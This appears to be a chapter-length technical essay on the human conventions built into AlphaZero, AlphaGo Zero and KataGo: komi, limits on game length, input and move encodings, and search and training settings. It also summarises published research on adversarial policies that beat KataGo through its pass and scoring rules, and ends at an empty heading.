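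The rules of Go determine the ideal komi, which equals Black's lead when both sides play perfectly. But Go has around 10¹⁷² possible positions, far too many to check, so the komi in use is a convention that people estimated from human games, which contain mistakes. It also seems to work reasonably well for much stronger players. In the 100 games between AlphaZero and AlphaGo Zero, White won 52, which is too close to half to show an advantage for either colour.

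### Limits on game length

AlphaGo Zero stopped any game that reached 722 half-moves, two for every point on the 19 × 19 board, and scored the position as it stood. Human games rarely last half as long, so the limit probably mattered mostly early in training, when both sides played almost at random and could keep refilling areas after captures.

AlphaZero's chess and shogi games ended in a draw at a maximum length "determined by typical game length". Silver and colleagues don't give the number there or say whether "typical" refers to human games or the program's own. The article in *Science* leaves such details to pseudocode in its supplementary material. A copy that erenon (2018) posted on GitHub, *Pseudo code of Alpha Zero*, sets the maximum at 512 for chess and shogi and 722 for Go. The pseudocode counts each player's move separately, so 512 corresponds to 256 moves by each player, almost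 four times the median length of the classical chess games that Tomašev and colleagues generated.

Chess games would end even without the 256-move limit, because the 50-move rule bounds their length. Each of the 16 pawns can move at most six times, which makes 96 pawn moves, and there can be at most 30 captures. For all the pawns to get past each other, at least eight of those captures must be made by pawns, so at least eight moves are counted twice. At most 96 + 30 − 8 = 118 moves can therefore restart the 50-move count, which limits a game to about 5,900 moves. The 256-move limit is an engineering setting that saves computing time by cutting off a few very long games.

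The result given to the network doesn't show whether a game was drawn by this setting or by a rule of chess. If a game reaches 512 half-moves while White is a queen ahead and about to give checkmate, z is 0 for every position in it, just as it would be after a draw by repetition. In the pseudocode, only the loop that plays the game checks the limit, so the search can favor a plan that needs more moves than the game has left.

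AlphaGo Zero also resigned games it was clearly losing, as human players do, though DeepMind's reason was to save computing time. The program set its resignation threshold automatically so that fewer than 5% of resigned games could have been won. To measure that share, it played 10% of its games to the end without resigning.

DeepMind left out at least one human convention for ending games. In shogi, a king that reaches the far side of the board is very hard to checkmate, so tournaments have "entering king" rules that settle such games by counting pieces. For AlphaZero's match against the shogi program Elmo, Silver and colleagues set Elmo's option for this rule to "NoEnteringKing".

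### Training on many sets of rules

KataGo, an open-source Go program by David Wu, treats many of these conventions as variables. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Professional-Level Go AIs*, explain that its self-play games vary in the following ways:

- whether scoring follows the Chinese approach (area) or the Japanese approach (territory);
- which repeated positions are illegal;
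- whether players can make moves that kill their own stones;
- whether a "tax" removes some of the points inside living groups;
- whether there is a "button", a small bonus that a player can take instead of moving.

KataGo also draws komi at random from a normal distribution with a mean of 7 and a standard deviation of 1, so about two-thirds of the values are between 6 and 8. The network receives the rule settings as inputs and can learn a different value for the same position under each set of rules. This makes its knowledge less dependent on any one convention. But its inputs contain more information about human practice than AlphaGo Zero's do, because the rule options are largely points on which Go players disagree.

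KataGo can use a modified version of Tromp-Taylor scoring that removes dead stones from areas controlled by a "pass-alive" group before counting. A group is pass-alive if the opponent couldn't capture it even if its owner passed on every turn. A program can check this exactly, without human judgement.

In the 5 × 5 position above, White's group is pass-alive. It has two separate areas on the right, and Black can't fill either completely without losing the stones inside. The modified rules would remove both dead stones, and White would win 15–10. Without the white stones at D3 and E3, there would be only one area, and Black could eventually capture the whole group if White kept passing. The rules would then leave the black stones in place, and Black would win 12–5.

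### The pass attack

Wang and colleagues exploited this part of the rules by training an adversary, a second Go program whose only purpose was to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. Its training resembled AlphaZero's, except that it played against KataGo instead of itself and used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's moves. The adversary trained for about 34 million time steps, 0.3% as many as KataGo.

The adversary won 999 of 1,000 games against KataGo playing without search. The researchers estimate that this version of KataGo is about as strong as a top-100 European player, yet human amateurs could easily beat the adversary. The adversary surrounded a small corner, let KataGo take the rest of the board, and scattered weak stones across KataGo's area. KataGo estimated that it was very likely to win and passed without capturing those stones. The adversary then passed too, which ended the game.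 The adversary scored its corner, but KataGo got no points for empty areas that also touched the adversary's stones.

Search makes the attack much less effective, because a search that considers passing can find that the opponent's reply would end the game with a loss. The 2022 paper reports that the adversary won up to 54% of games when KataGo used 64 simulations per move, and did poorly at 128 or more. FAR AI's *Adversarial policies in Go*, a later account from the research group behind the attack, reports that it works only up to around 8 simulations, where the adversary won 87.8% of games.

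Many Go players thought the result was a technicality. In the forum thread *Adversarial Policies Beat Professional-Level Go AIs*, one commenter objected that KataGo would have won these games under the rules people use, because human players would have agreed that the adversary's stones were dead. On this view, the researchers had used computer rules to test a program designed for humans.

Wang and colleagues reply that KataGo lost under rules it had trained on and was configured to use. All its rule sets score games automatically, and the researchers had switched off the optional features that make it pass more like a human. The modified Tromp-Taylor rules were at least as common in its training as any other combination of rules. Wu estimated their share at a few per cent, or perhaps 10–20% ignoring differences that don't affect the attack. KataGo's areas in these games weren't pass-alive,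 so the rules didn't remove the adversary's stones.

This answers the claim that KataGo was playing by different rules, but it doesn't show that training gave the network many examples of the danger. Another commenter in the thread argued that large areas full of hopeless enemy stones may be rare in self-play, so the network would have had little training in when passing there loses. The commenter also doubted that fixing this was worthwhile, since search already handles the problem and the fix would use some of the network's capacity.

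KataGo may have passed so readily because it had learned a general habit of leaving dead stones alone. The modified rules remove some dead stones automatically, so capturing them gained nothing in many training games. The network may then have applied the habit to positions the rules didn't cover. If so, a human custom influenced the network's behaviour through the scoring rule alone, without any human games in the training data.

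The researchers then blocked the attack by preventing KataGo from passing until it had no legal moves left outside its own pass-alive territory. The original adversary lost all 1,000 games against this version. A new adversary, trained against the modified KataGo, lured it into building a large ring of stones and then captured the ring. This adversary won 97.3% of its games against an unmodified KataGo that used 4,096 simulations per move. These wins came from capturing living stones that KataGo had misjudged, so they didn't depend on how the rules treat dead stones.

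## How positions and moves are encoded

Silver and colleagues had to decide how to represent chess positions and moves as numbers before AlphaZero could learn the game. They used grids for both, and report that training "worked robustly for many reasonable choices".

### The input planes

AlphaZero receives a chess position as a stack of 119 feature planes, each with one number for every square. Twelve of them show where the pieces are. Six planes are for the player whose turn it is, one for each kind of piece, and six are for the opponent. A plane has a 1 wherever there is a piece of its kind and a 0 on every other square. If both players start by moving the pawn in front of their king two squares, White's pawn plane on the next turn is:

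```
8   0 0 0 0 0 0 0 0
7   0 0 0 0 0 0 0 0
6   0 0 0 0 0 0 0 0
5   0 0 0 0 0 0 0 0
4   0 0 0 0 1 0 0 0
3   0 0 0 0 0 0 0 0
2   1 1 1 1 0 1 1 1
1   0 0 0 0 0 0 0 0
    a b c d e f g h
```

Two more planes record how often the position has occurred in the game, bringing the total to 14 per position. The network receives these planes for the current position and each of the seven before it, for a total of 14 × 8 = 112. At the start of a game, the planes for the missing earlier positions contain only zeros.

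The other seven planes each repeat a single number on all 64 squares:

- one for the colour of the player to move;
- one for the total number of moves so far;
- two for the player's right to castle, on the king's side and the queen's side;
- two for the opponent's right to castle;
- one for the number of moves since the last capture or pawn move.

The total is 112 + 7 = 119 planes, or 8 × 8 × 119 = 7,616 numbers for each position.

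With a separate plane for each kind of piece, each kind has its own weights and none starts with a larger effect. A single plane could show all the pieces if they were numbered from 1 to 6, as they are in Toledo Atomchess. However, a network multiplies its inputs by weights, so a piece numbered 6 would start with six times the effect of a piece numbered 1, and an arbitrary numbering would influence early learning.

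The same scheme gives different totals for the three games:

| Planes | Chess | Shogi | Go |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player's pieces | 6 | 14 | 1 |
| Opponent's pieces | 6 | 14 | 1 |
| Repetitions | 2 | 3 | – |
| Captured pieces held by the players | – | 14 | – |
| **Subtotal for one position** | 14 | 45 | 2 |
| **Subtotal for eight positions** | 112 | 360 | 16 |
| Colour | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Total number of moves | 1 | 1 | – |
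| Castling | 4 | – | – |
| Moves without progress | 1 | – | – |
| **Total** | 119 | 362 | 17 |

The shogi encoding has so many planes partly because most pieces can promote, which makes 14 kinds in all. Players can also put captured pieces back on the board as their own, so the input must also include how many of each type each player holds.

### What the current board leaves out

The placement of pieces on a chessboard doesn't show everything that matters about the position. A king on its starting square may have moved and come back, which would rule out castling. The placement also doesn't show how close the game is to a draw by repetition or under the 50-move rule.

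Some of this information is in the seven earlier positions. AlphaZero has no plane for *en passant*, for example, but comparing the current position with the previous one shows whether an enemy pawn has just advanced two squares. The right to castle can depend on a move from much earlier in the game, so it needs planes of its own.

A Go encoding needs earlier board positions because the rules forbid repetition, as Silver and colleagues explain in the AlphaGo Zero paper. In the most common case, the recapture of a single stone, one earlier position is enough to identify the forbidden move. The paper doesn't explain why the designers chose to encode eight positions.

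In chess, a history of eight positions is just long enough to cover the fastest threefold repetition. Each player moves a piece out and back, which takes four half-moves, and then both do it again. Just before the third appearance of the position, the first was seven half-moves ago and the second was three. The fit may be a coincidence, since the designers had already used eight positions for Go. The network may not be able to predict slower repetitions, but the search can, because the simulator has a complete record of the game.

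The number of repetition planes also reflects the rules. Chess has two, and the game ends when a position appears for the third time. Shogi has three, and its limit is the fourth appearance. The designers didn't need a plane for the final appearance because the network never has to choose a move after it.

The 50-move limit is even easier to find in the inputs of Leela Chess Zero, an open-source recreation of AlphaZero. According to *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026), these inputs include the number of half-moves since the last capture or pawn move, divided by 100. This value reaches 1 exactly at the 50-move limit, and someone reading the inputs would probably notice such a round number.

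Silver and colleagues don't say why they included the total number of moves. It could help the network predict draws in games that are about to reach the program's maximum length.

### Turning the board

AlphaZero turns the board to the perspective of the player to move. If a program does this by flipping the board from top to bottom, Black's pawn move from e7 to e5 has the same encoding as White's move from e2 to e4. Whatever the network learns from playing White then also applies to Black. *The neural network of the Stockfish chess engine* gives the same reason for Stockfish's use of "my pawn" and "their pawn" instead of "white pawn" and "black pawn".

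Flipping the board works because the rules of chess treat the two colours alike, except that White moves first. After the flip, a position has the same value under perfect play whichever colour is to move, so the colour plane adds nothing useful. In *Representation Matters for Mastering Chess*, Czech, Blüml and colleagues (2023) removed the plane from their version of AlphaZero's input because it could bias the network towards White regardless of the position.

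In Go, the colour plane is necessary because of komi. Suppose komi is 7.5 and the player to move is 7 points ahead on the board at the end of the game. White wins by half a point if that player is Black, and by 14.5 points if that player is White. The network receives the same stone positions in both cases, and the AlphaGo Zero paper explains that "the komi is not observable" from them.

The colour plane contains only ones or zeros, so AlphaGo Zero's network never receives the komi value of 7.5. It learns from the results of games how far ahead Black needs to be. KataGo trains with many different values of komi, so its network needs the number itself. It receives komi divided by 15, with the sign depending on whose turn it is (Wu, 2019, *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*).

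### The symmetries of Go

Rotating and reflecting the board gives eight equivalent versions of a Go position, counting the original. For example, a stone in the fourth column and third row is equivalent to one in the third column and fourth row, or at any of six other points.

AlphaGo Zero used the symmetries of the Go board in two ways. Its training data included all eight rotations and reflections of each position. During a search, the program also chose one of the eight at random each time it used the network to evaluate a position. If the network misjudged some patterns only in certain orientations, these errors would partly cancel out over many evaluations.

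AlphaZero did not use symmetries, even for Go, because its designers wanted a method that didn't assume any. It still beat the version of AlphaGo Zero that had trained for three days, by 60 games to 40. But AlphaZero had learned from 21 million games, more than four times as many, so its win doesn't show that the symmetries were useless to AlphaGo Zero. Using them may be a way to learn the same things from fewer games.

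An earlier experiment supports this explanation. Clark and Storkey (2014), in *Teaching Deep Convolutional Neural Networks to Play Go*, trained a small network on records of human games and built reflection symmetry into it. The network predicted 36.8% of moves correctly, but only 35.0% without the built-in symmetry. Removing any other single feature caused a smaller drop.

Chess has a more limited symmetry than Go, and AlphaZero doesn't use it. Once both players have lost the right to castle, reflecting the board from left to right doesn't change a position's value. Like the symmetries of Go, this follows from the rules. Building it into a program saves training time without giving the network any information about people.

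### The move planes

AlphaZero's policy output for chess is also a stack of planes. There are 73, so the network produces 8 × 8 × 73 = 4,672 numbers. The square within a plane is the one that the piece leaves, and the plane specifies how the piece moves:

- 56 planes are for moves that a queen could make, with eight compass directions and distances of one to seven squares (8 × 7 = 56);
- 8 planes are for the knight's eight jumps;
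- 9 planes are for underpromotions, in which a pawn reaches the last row and becomes a rook, bishop or knight instead of a queen. The pawn can move straight ahead or capture to either side, which makes 3 × 3 = 9.

The first 56 planes cover the ordinary moves of every piece except the knight, because rooks, bishops, kings and pawns all move in directions that a queen can. Castling has no plane of its own, and Monroe and colleagues note that programs usually encode it as a king move two squares to the side.

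For example, a pawn moving from e2 to e4 starts on square 12 if the squares are numbered row by row from 0 (a1) to 63 (h8). Its move of two squares north is in plane 1 if the planes are numbered from 0 and start with the seven distances north. If all the outputs are then numbered from 0, square by square with 73 per square, this move is number 73 × 12 + 1 = 877.

A pawn on e7 is on square 52. If it moves to e8 and becomes a queen, the program encodes this as an ordinary move of one square north. That is plane 0, so the move is number 73 × 52 + 0 = 3,796. If the pawn becomes a knight instead, the move is in one of the underpromotion planes, numbered 64 to 72. If plane 64 is for moving straight ahead and becoming a knight, the move is number 3,796 + 64 = 3,860.

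About 60% of the 4,672 outputs can never be legal moves. A piece on e4 can't move seven squares north, for example, because it would leave the board. Counted from every square of an empty board, a queen has 1,456 moves and a knight has 336. Pawns can reach the last row in 22 ways, each with three underpromotions, which adds 66. The total is 1,858, and the remaining outputs exist only because a stack of full grids is convenient.

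The network can also give probability to moves that are legal in some positions but not in the current one. The program sets these probabilities to zero and scales up the rest so they add up to 1. If the legal moves have a total probability of 0.6, a legal move with 0.3 ends up with 0.3 / 0.6 = 0.5. The network doesn't have to learn which moves are legal, because the simulator supplies this information for every position.

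The output for shogi has 139 planes on a 9 × 9 board, or 11,259 possible moves. Of these planes, 66 encode ordinary moves, 66 encode the same moves with promotion, and 7 encode putting captured pieces back on the board. The output for Go is a list of only 362 moves, one for each point of the board and one for passing.

### The queen as the default promotion

The rules of chess let a pawn become a queen, rook, bishop or knight, with none as the default. AlphaZero's encoding makes the queen the default by using the same planes for queen promotions as for ordinary moves and giving the other three promotions their own planes. Making the knight the default would also have required 73 planes. The designers presumably chose the queen because it is the strongest piece and nearly always the best choice. The standard chess term "underpromotion", which they adopted, reflects the same judgement.

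The encoding's treatment of queens reflects knowledge of good play as well as of the rules, although the paper doesn't list it separately as domain knowledge. Someone reading the code could infer that the designers thought queens were usually best, but the queen's strength follows from the rules of chess.

Although promotion to a queen is the default, an untrained network is as likely to favour one promotion as another, because each of the four has its own output and the weights are random. The default could have an effect during training, because the outputs in one plane share weights across the board. Learning that moving a pawn one square forward is often good may also raise the probability of promoting to a queen. The underpromotion planes don't benefit in this way, and they apply less often.

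This advantage is probably small. Silver and colleagues also tried a flat list of moves for chess and shogi instead of planes, and report that the final result was "almost identical", although training was slightly slower. If sharing weights across the whole board makes so little difference, sharing them between pawn moves and promotions is unlikely to matter much. Training again with the knight as the default would test this directly, but they don't report doing so.

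Other encodings have no default promotion piece. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (Monroe and Chalmers, 2024) describes a network that scores each pair of starting and destination squares, giving 64 × 64 = 4,096 scores. For promotions, it computes an adjustment for each of the four possible pieces and adds it to the score. The paper's largest network played better than AlphaZero's when both were used without search, but it also had a different design and used much more computation per move, so the promotion encoding can't account for much of the improvement.

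### Why the order of the planes doesn't matter

Czech and colleagues list their piece planes in the order pawn, knight, bishop, rook, queen, king, which is close to how chess books rank the pieces by value. The network cannot use this order as a hint about which pieces are worth more.

The reason is in the first layer of the network, which in AlphaGo Zero consists of 256 filters. Each filter covers a 3 × 3 block of squares, multiplies every number in the block by a weight, and adds up the results. For filter k centred on the square (x, y), the sum is

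h_k(x, y) = Σ_c Σ_i Σ_j w_{k,c,i,j} · s_c(x + i, y + j)

Here s_c is plane c, and i and j run from −1 to 1 to cover the 3 × 3 block. For chess, a layer of this size has 256 × 119 × 9 = 274,176 weights.

If the pawn plane and the queen plane are swapped, and their weights are swapped too, every sum stays the same because the order of addition doesn't change the total. Programs normally draw all the initial weights in a layer independently from the same distribution, so the swapped weights are as likely as the original ones.

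The two networks still play identically after training. Because they give the same outputs, they make the same errors and receive the same corrections, except that the pawn and queen weights are exchanged. The penalty on large weights is also the same for both, since it depends only on the sum of the squared weights.

The trained network learns nothing from the order of the planes. Reordering them can change the result of a single training run, because the pieces get different random numbers, but repeating the run with new random numbers causes the same kind of change, and reordering has no effect on average. Someone reading the code can learn from the order how the designers thought about the pieces. Someone reading the inputs could notice the order too, but only if they received the planes as a numbered list instead of an unordered set.

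The same argument applies to the order of the 73 move planes, as long as the program that reads the output uses the new order. It doesn't apply to the choice of which moves share a plane, because moves on the same plane also share weights.

### Why the layout of the squares does matter

Shuffling the squares, with the same random arrangement for every board position, would be a much bigger change. No information would be lost, since anyone who knew the arrangement could undo it. But a 3 × 3 filter would combine nine unrelated squares, and a different nine at each point on the board.

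Rearranging a convolutional network's weights can't undo a fixed shuffle of the board's squares, because each filter applies the same nine weights to a plane at every position. A weight that represents "one square ahead" in the normal layout would represent a different direction and distance at each position after the shuffle. A network with an independent weight for every input number would be unaffected on average, but it would have to learn the same pattern separately in every part of the board.

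The grid gives a convolutional network useful information about which squares are adjacent. This information comes from the rules, which let kings and most pawns move only to nearby squares, not from people. The grid suits Go especially well because the capture of stones depends on the points next to them. Silver and colleagues acknowledge that it suits chess and shogi less well, since a queen can cross the board in one move. Each layer of 3 × 3 filters passes information only one square further, so it takes seven layers to connect opposite edges of a chessboard.

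Convolutional networks also need input that marks the edge of the board. Leela's input has two constant features for this purpose, one always 0 and one always 1. A filter that extends past the edge reads only zeros there, so the edge is where the ones stop. Leela's newer networks no longer use convolution, so Monroe and colleagues call the two constants relics, which they kept for compatibility with the rest of the software.

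### How much the encoding affects playing strength

Several teams have tested how much changes like these matter. Most of them report the results as Elo ratings, which predict the score between two players. If one player is rated d points higher, that player's expected score is

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

with a draw counting as half a win. A lead of 100 points gives an expected score of about 64%.

Wu removed KataGo's inputs that reflect Go-specific knowledge, along with two minor shortcuts for ending games. Czech and colleagues added 15 chess planes and removed two. Monroe and colleagues compared three ways to represent the locations of the squares in a network.

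| Comparison | Rating difference | Expected score of the stronger version |
|---|---|---|
| Wu: KataGo with its Go-specific inputs and shortcuts, against KataGo without them | 161 | 72% |
| Czech and colleagues: extended chess input against the original | 97 ± 30 | 64% |
| Monroe and colleagues: relative positions against absolute positions | 40 | 56% |
| Monroe and colleagues: adaptive positions against absolute positions | 83 | 62% |

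The rows aren't directly comparable, because the experiments used different games, opponents and amounts of training. Wu's figures come from runs of about two days, and the networks in the last two rows chose their moves without search.

#### Extra inputs for Go and chess

KataGo's extra inputs mark stones close to capture, pass-alive areas, and stones that the opponent can capture in a ladder. A ladder is a series of forced moves that can run diagonally across the whole board. Human beginners learn about ladders early, but AlphaGo Zero learned them only late in its training, which surprised Silver and colleagues. Local filters may have trouble with ladders because the outcome can depend on a stone in the opposite corner.

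Without the extra inputs and shortcuts, KataGo needed about 1.55 times as much training to reach the same rating. This is a substantial difference, but Wu found similar ones for changes that don't depend on Go. For example, KataGo needed 1.60 times as much training without a network component that combines information from the whole board. KataGo also learned to play well without the extra inputs, so they mainly sped up the learning of facts it could have learned without them.

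Czech and colleagues added planes to their network's input, including a checkerboard pattern, the pieces giving check, the number of pieces of each type, and the difference between the two players' pieces. All of this follows from the original planes, but the network no longer has to calculate it. The improvement was almost entirely in predicting who would win. Accuracy at predicting moves rose only from 58.63% to 58.67%.

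These networks learned from more than a million games by strong human players, so the experiment doesn't show how much the same planes would help in self-play. The original input also had 39 planes instead of AlphaZero's 119, mainly because it recorded the last eight moves rather than eight complete positions.

One of the new planes shows whether each player has exactly one bishop, with the two bishops on squares of opposite colours. Chess players pay attention to this because such endgames are often drawn even when one side has extra pawns. Including the plane therefore reflects a human judgement about what is worth noticing, although the tendency to draw follows from the rules of chess.

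The researchers tested the new input, together with a new way of predicting results, on 15 drawn positions of this kind. A perfect network would give each one a value of 0. The old network was off by 0.45 on average and the new one by 0.40, so the human concept helped only a little here, if at all.

These extended inputs can reveal more about people than AlphaZero's can. They include ladders in Go and bishops of opposite colours in chess, which the rules of those games don't mention. Someone chose these facts from the huge number that follow from the rules, and that choice shows which patterns human players find important.

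Monroe and colleagues found in early experiments that leaving out Leela's input planes for repetition, castling, colour and moves without progress didn't noticeably affect performance. They trained their networks on games that Leela had already played, using a search that knew the rules, so the training targets already reflected many of the rules' consequences. Leela still uses these inputs. The network that *Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026) describes receives 112 numbers for each square, including the current position, the seven before it, and the same special-rule information.

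#### Positions in transformers

Leela's newer networks are transformers, the type of network behind most language models. A chess transformer treats each of the 64 squares as a separate item, or token, and a mechanism called attention determines how much each square's calculation uses information from every other square. Attention ignores the order of the tokens, so without added information about where each square is, the network couldn't distinguish a bishop in the corner from one in the centre.

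Designers of transformers for language and images often make attention weaker between tokens that are further apart. Monroe and Chalmers argue that this is the wrong approach for chess, where a bishop may have more to do with a distant square on its diagonal than with the square beside it. They and Monroe's later team compared methods that make different assumptions about the board:

- *Absolute positions* give each square its own set of adjustable numbers. The network has to learn from games how the squares are related.
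- *Relative positions* give each combination of horizontal and vertical distance its own adjustable number. This builds in the rows and columns of the board, so two squares to the right means the same thing everywhere.
- *Adaptive positions*, which Monroe and colleagues call Geometric Attention Bias, calculate an adjustment for every pair of squares from the current position. The relationship between two squares can change when, for example, a diagonal opens.

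The 2024 study compared absolute position encoding, relative position encoding and a flexible method that adds adjustable vectors to the attention calculation. The networks predicted the search's preferred move in 57.4% of board positions with absolute encoding, 58.2% with relative encoding and 59.3% with the flexible method. Replacing absolute encoding with the flexible method therefore added 1.9 percentage points, slightly more than the 1.5 or so that doubling a network of that size would add.

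In the 2026 study, the adaptive method gained 83 points over absolute positions. A smaller adaptive network, with about two-thirds as many weights, was about as strong as the absolute one. Monroe and colleagues also tested a large adaptive network in the complete Leela program, where it was 105 to 112 points stronger than a convolutional network of similar size at three time limits. The two networks differed in their whole design, so only part of that gain can come from the position encoding.

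The adaptive method's advantage doesn't come from more built-in knowledge of the board, since its published formula contains no rows, columns or piece movements. If its initial weights are independent and random, shuffling the squares would make no difference on average, as with absolute positions. Of the three methods, only the relative one builds in the grid, and it came second. Knowledge of chess helped the designers see that the network needed a flexible way to relate squares, but the network had to learn those relationships from games.

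Monroe and colleagues found that in one part of their large network, attention early in the game connects squares that are a move apart for various pieces. Later, when kings become more active, it concentrates on squares a king's move apart. Monroe and Chalmers found a component in their network that connects squares of the same colour, the pattern that Czech and colleagues had supplied as a separate plane.

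## The search algorithm and training settings

People wrote the tree search that improves on the network's first guesses and, directly or with tuning software, chose its constants.

### One search, step by step

For each legal move in a position, the search stores four numbers: the policy's probability P, the number of simulations N that have followed the move, the total W of the values those simulations returned, and the average Q = W / N. In AlphaGo Zero, N, W and Q all start at 0. In each simulation, the program repeatedly takes the move with the highest Q + U until it reaches a position that isn't in the tree. The network supplies that position's value and the probabilities of its moves. The program then adds 1 to N and the new value to W for every move it took, reversing the value's sign for the opponent's moves because the players have opposite goals.

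The formula for U is

U(s, a) = c · P(s, a) · √(Σ_b N(s, b)) / (1 + N(s, a))

where Σ_b N(s, b) is the total number of visits to all the moves in the position and c controls how much the search explores. As the search keeps visiting a move, its U shrinks, so Q gradually matters more.

Suppose a position has three legal moves, c is 1, and the search has run 16 simulations, so the square root is 4.

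| Move | P | N | Q | U | Q + U |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 8 | 0 | 0.6 × 4 / 9 = 0.267 | 0.267 |
| B | 0.3 | 7 | 0.1 | 0.3 × 4 / 8 = 0.150 | 0.250 |
| C | 0.1 | 1 | −0.1 | 0.1 × 4 / 2 = 0.200 | 0.100 |

The next simulation follows A. If it reaches a position worth −0.18 to the player choosing between A, B and C, A's total falls from 0 to −0.18 and its average to −0.18 / 9 = −0.02. The square root rises to about 4.12. A now scores −0.02 + 0.6 × 4.12 / 10 = 0.227 and B scores 0.1 + 0.3 × 4.12 / 8 = 0.255, so the search selects B next.

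If the three averages stay near 0, 0.1 and −0.1, the counts after 800 simulations will be about 149, 639 and 12. The search therefore lowers A from the policy's 60% to 19% and raises B from 30% to 80%. Training then moves the policy towards the search's percentages.

Wu notes that if every move had the same average value, the visits would be roughly proportional to P, so the search would return about the same probabilities it started with. The formula itself therefore contains no information about which moves are good. Any improvement comes from the network's values and the simulator's results.

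The search resembles human thinking in one way, by looking at few moves. Plaat (2020) recalls in *Learning to Play* that researchers long wrote game programs to try every move, until Monte Carlo tree search introduced sampling in 2006, which skips some moves by design. AlphaZero examined about 80,000 chess positions per second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million, and Silver and colleagues call its selective approach arguably more "human-like". But any player with limited time has a reason to concentrate on promising moves. Marcus also doubts that people have Monte Carlo tree search wired into them, so the algorithm is a poor guide to how they think.

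### The opponent in the search tree

In the AlphaGo Zero paper, Silver and colleagues describe their method as most directly applicable to "zero-sum games of perfect information". The search makes four assumptions:

- there are two players, and one player's gain is the other's loss;
- they take turns;
- both can see the whole position;
- the opponent chooses moves in the same way as the system itself.

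The rules of chess, shogi and Go already guarantee the first three. The last is a decision about how to search, because the rules allow an opponent to play badly. When a simulation reaches the opponent's turn, the program applies the same formula with the same network, from the opponent's perspective.

This affects which moves the system prefers. Suppose it can choose between a quiet move worth 0.05 and a trap, where one of the opponent's ten replies draws and the other nine lose. Against a person who finds the drawing reply half the time, the trap is worth 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. But the search soon concentrates the opponent's visits on the drawing reply, so the trap's value falls towards 0 and the system plays the quiet move.

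In a zero-sum game, it is safe to assume a strong opponent, because a player who can force a result against perfect play can force at least that result against anyone. But the system's own play is imperfect, and its errors affect both sides of the search tree. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, warns that training against the current version of oneself can cause overfitting. It suggests drawing opponents from stored past versions, but adds that programs trained this way can still lose to adversarial attacks. The ring captures that beat KataGo may have worked partly because KataGo rarely faced an opponent that tried them.

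*Know your Enemy* (2023) describes a related problem in the video game Pommerman. One of its search methods uses a fixed model to predict what the other players will do. The method can't converge to the best strategy if they behave differently from the model.

A system trained this way needs some notion of an opponent, since it can't evaluate a move without considering the replies. KataGo is even trained explicitly to predict the opponent's next move, where the opponent is another copy of KataGo rather than a human player. Wu added this training target because it helps the network learn, and the program never uses the prediction to choose a move.

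Modelling a particular kind of opponent takes extra work. *Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2021), a review of the method, treats opponent modelling as a separate topic that draws on game theory and psychology. *AlphaDDA* (2021) starts from a fully trained AlphaZero system and adjusts its strength to make it a suitable training partner for humans, which would be unnecessary if AlphaZero already adapted to them.

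### The settings and where they came from

The two DeepMind papers give these settings for training:

| Setting | AlphaGo Zero | AlphaZero |
|---|---|---|
| Simulations per move | 1,600 | 800 |
| Search constants | Tuned automatically | Reused from AlphaGo Zero |
| Share of noise in the starting probabilities | 25% | 25% |
| Noise parameter α | 0.03 | 0.3 (chess), 0.15 (shogi), 0.03 (Go) |
| Test for a new network | Must win more than 55% of 400 games | None |
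| Positions per training step | 2,048 | 4,096 |
| Initial learning rate | 0.01 | 0.2 |

The papers don't explain the choice of 800 or 1,600 simulations. Wu describes a trade-off that any designer would face. The value benefits from many quick games, because each game gives only one result to learn from, while the policy benefits from long searches, because a short search rarely departs far from its starting probabilities. Wu cites informal tests in which the best number for the policy was not far from 800. KataGo uses long searches on a quarter of its turns and short ones on the rest. Without this variation, it needed 1.37 times as much training to reach the same strength. The best number of simulations therefore seems to depend mostly on the game and the algorithm.

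#### Temperature, resignation and testing

The program chooses each move with probability proportional to N^(1/τ), where N is the move's visit count and τ is a setting called temperature. AlphaGo Zero used τ = 1 for the first 30 moves of each training game, so it would play A in the example above 19% of the time. After that it used a temperature close to 0, so it would always play the most visited move, B. Silver and colleagues used the higher temperature to make the games cover a diverse set of positions, but they don't say why they stopped at 30 moves.

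AlphaGo Zero resigned when its estimates for both the current position and its best move fell below a threshold. A resigned game counts as a loss, so the 5% limit on mistaken resignations lets a few games enter training with the wrong winner. In its matches, AlphaZero resigned when its estimated chance of winning fell to 5%, while Stockfish and Elmo resigned after ten consecutive moves at −900 centipawns. The centipawn, a unit human players would recognise, is a hundredth of a pawn, so this is a deficit of nine pawns, or about a queen.

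The 55% test was meant to avoid replacing a network because of chance results. Two equally strong players would each win 200 of 400 games on average, with a standard deviation of √(400 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 10. The threshold of 220 wins is two standard deviations above the average, so an equally strong network would pass only about 2% of the time. Two standard deviations is a customary cut-off in science, although the paper doesn't mention this. AlphaZero dropped the test and always used its latest network.

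#### Automatic tuning

DeepMind's team used Bayesian optimisation to set the constants in AlphaGo Zero's search. In *Bayesian Optimization in AlphaGo* (2018), Chen, Huang and colleagues explain how the method had worked for the earlier AlphaGo. They had first tried adjusting one setting at a time, playing 1,000 games for each value. On 400 graphics processors, each value took about 6.7 hours, so testing five values for each of six settings would have taken more than eight days.

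Bayesian optimisation needed only 50 games for each combination of settings. The program used the results to build a statistical model that estimated the win rate for combinations it hadn't tried, along with the uncertainty of each estimate. It then tested the combination with the highest expected improvement,

EI(θ) = E[max(f(θ) − f*, 0)]

where θ is a combination of settings, f(θ) is its uncertain win rate and f* is the target to beat, usually the best win rate so far. A combination can score well because the model predicts a high win rate or because the model is very unsure about it.

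Two rounds of tuning the search before the match with Lee Sedol raised AlphaGo's win rate against its untuned version from 50% to 63.2% and 64.4%, respectively. The best values were very different from those the team had set by hand. Some settings also depended on each other, so changing one or two at a time would not have found the best combination.

Because the constants were tuned, they are weak evidence of what the designers believed. People still chose the formula, which of its settings to tune, and the goal of winning more games. Silver and colleagues reused the constants in AlphaZero for all three games, so its chess search used values that came from Go.

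Human games indirectly influenced AlphaGo Zero's search, although the program did not train on them. AlphaGo, which had learned from expert games, originally judged positions with both its value network and roll-outs, which are games played quickly to the end. As AlphaGo improved, the tuning gave more weight to the value network, and Chen and colleagues report that this eventually led the team to abandon roll-outs. These results helped shape AlphaGo Zero's design. Its final constants came from tuning with a network from one of its own preliminary runs.

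### Working backwards from the exploration noise

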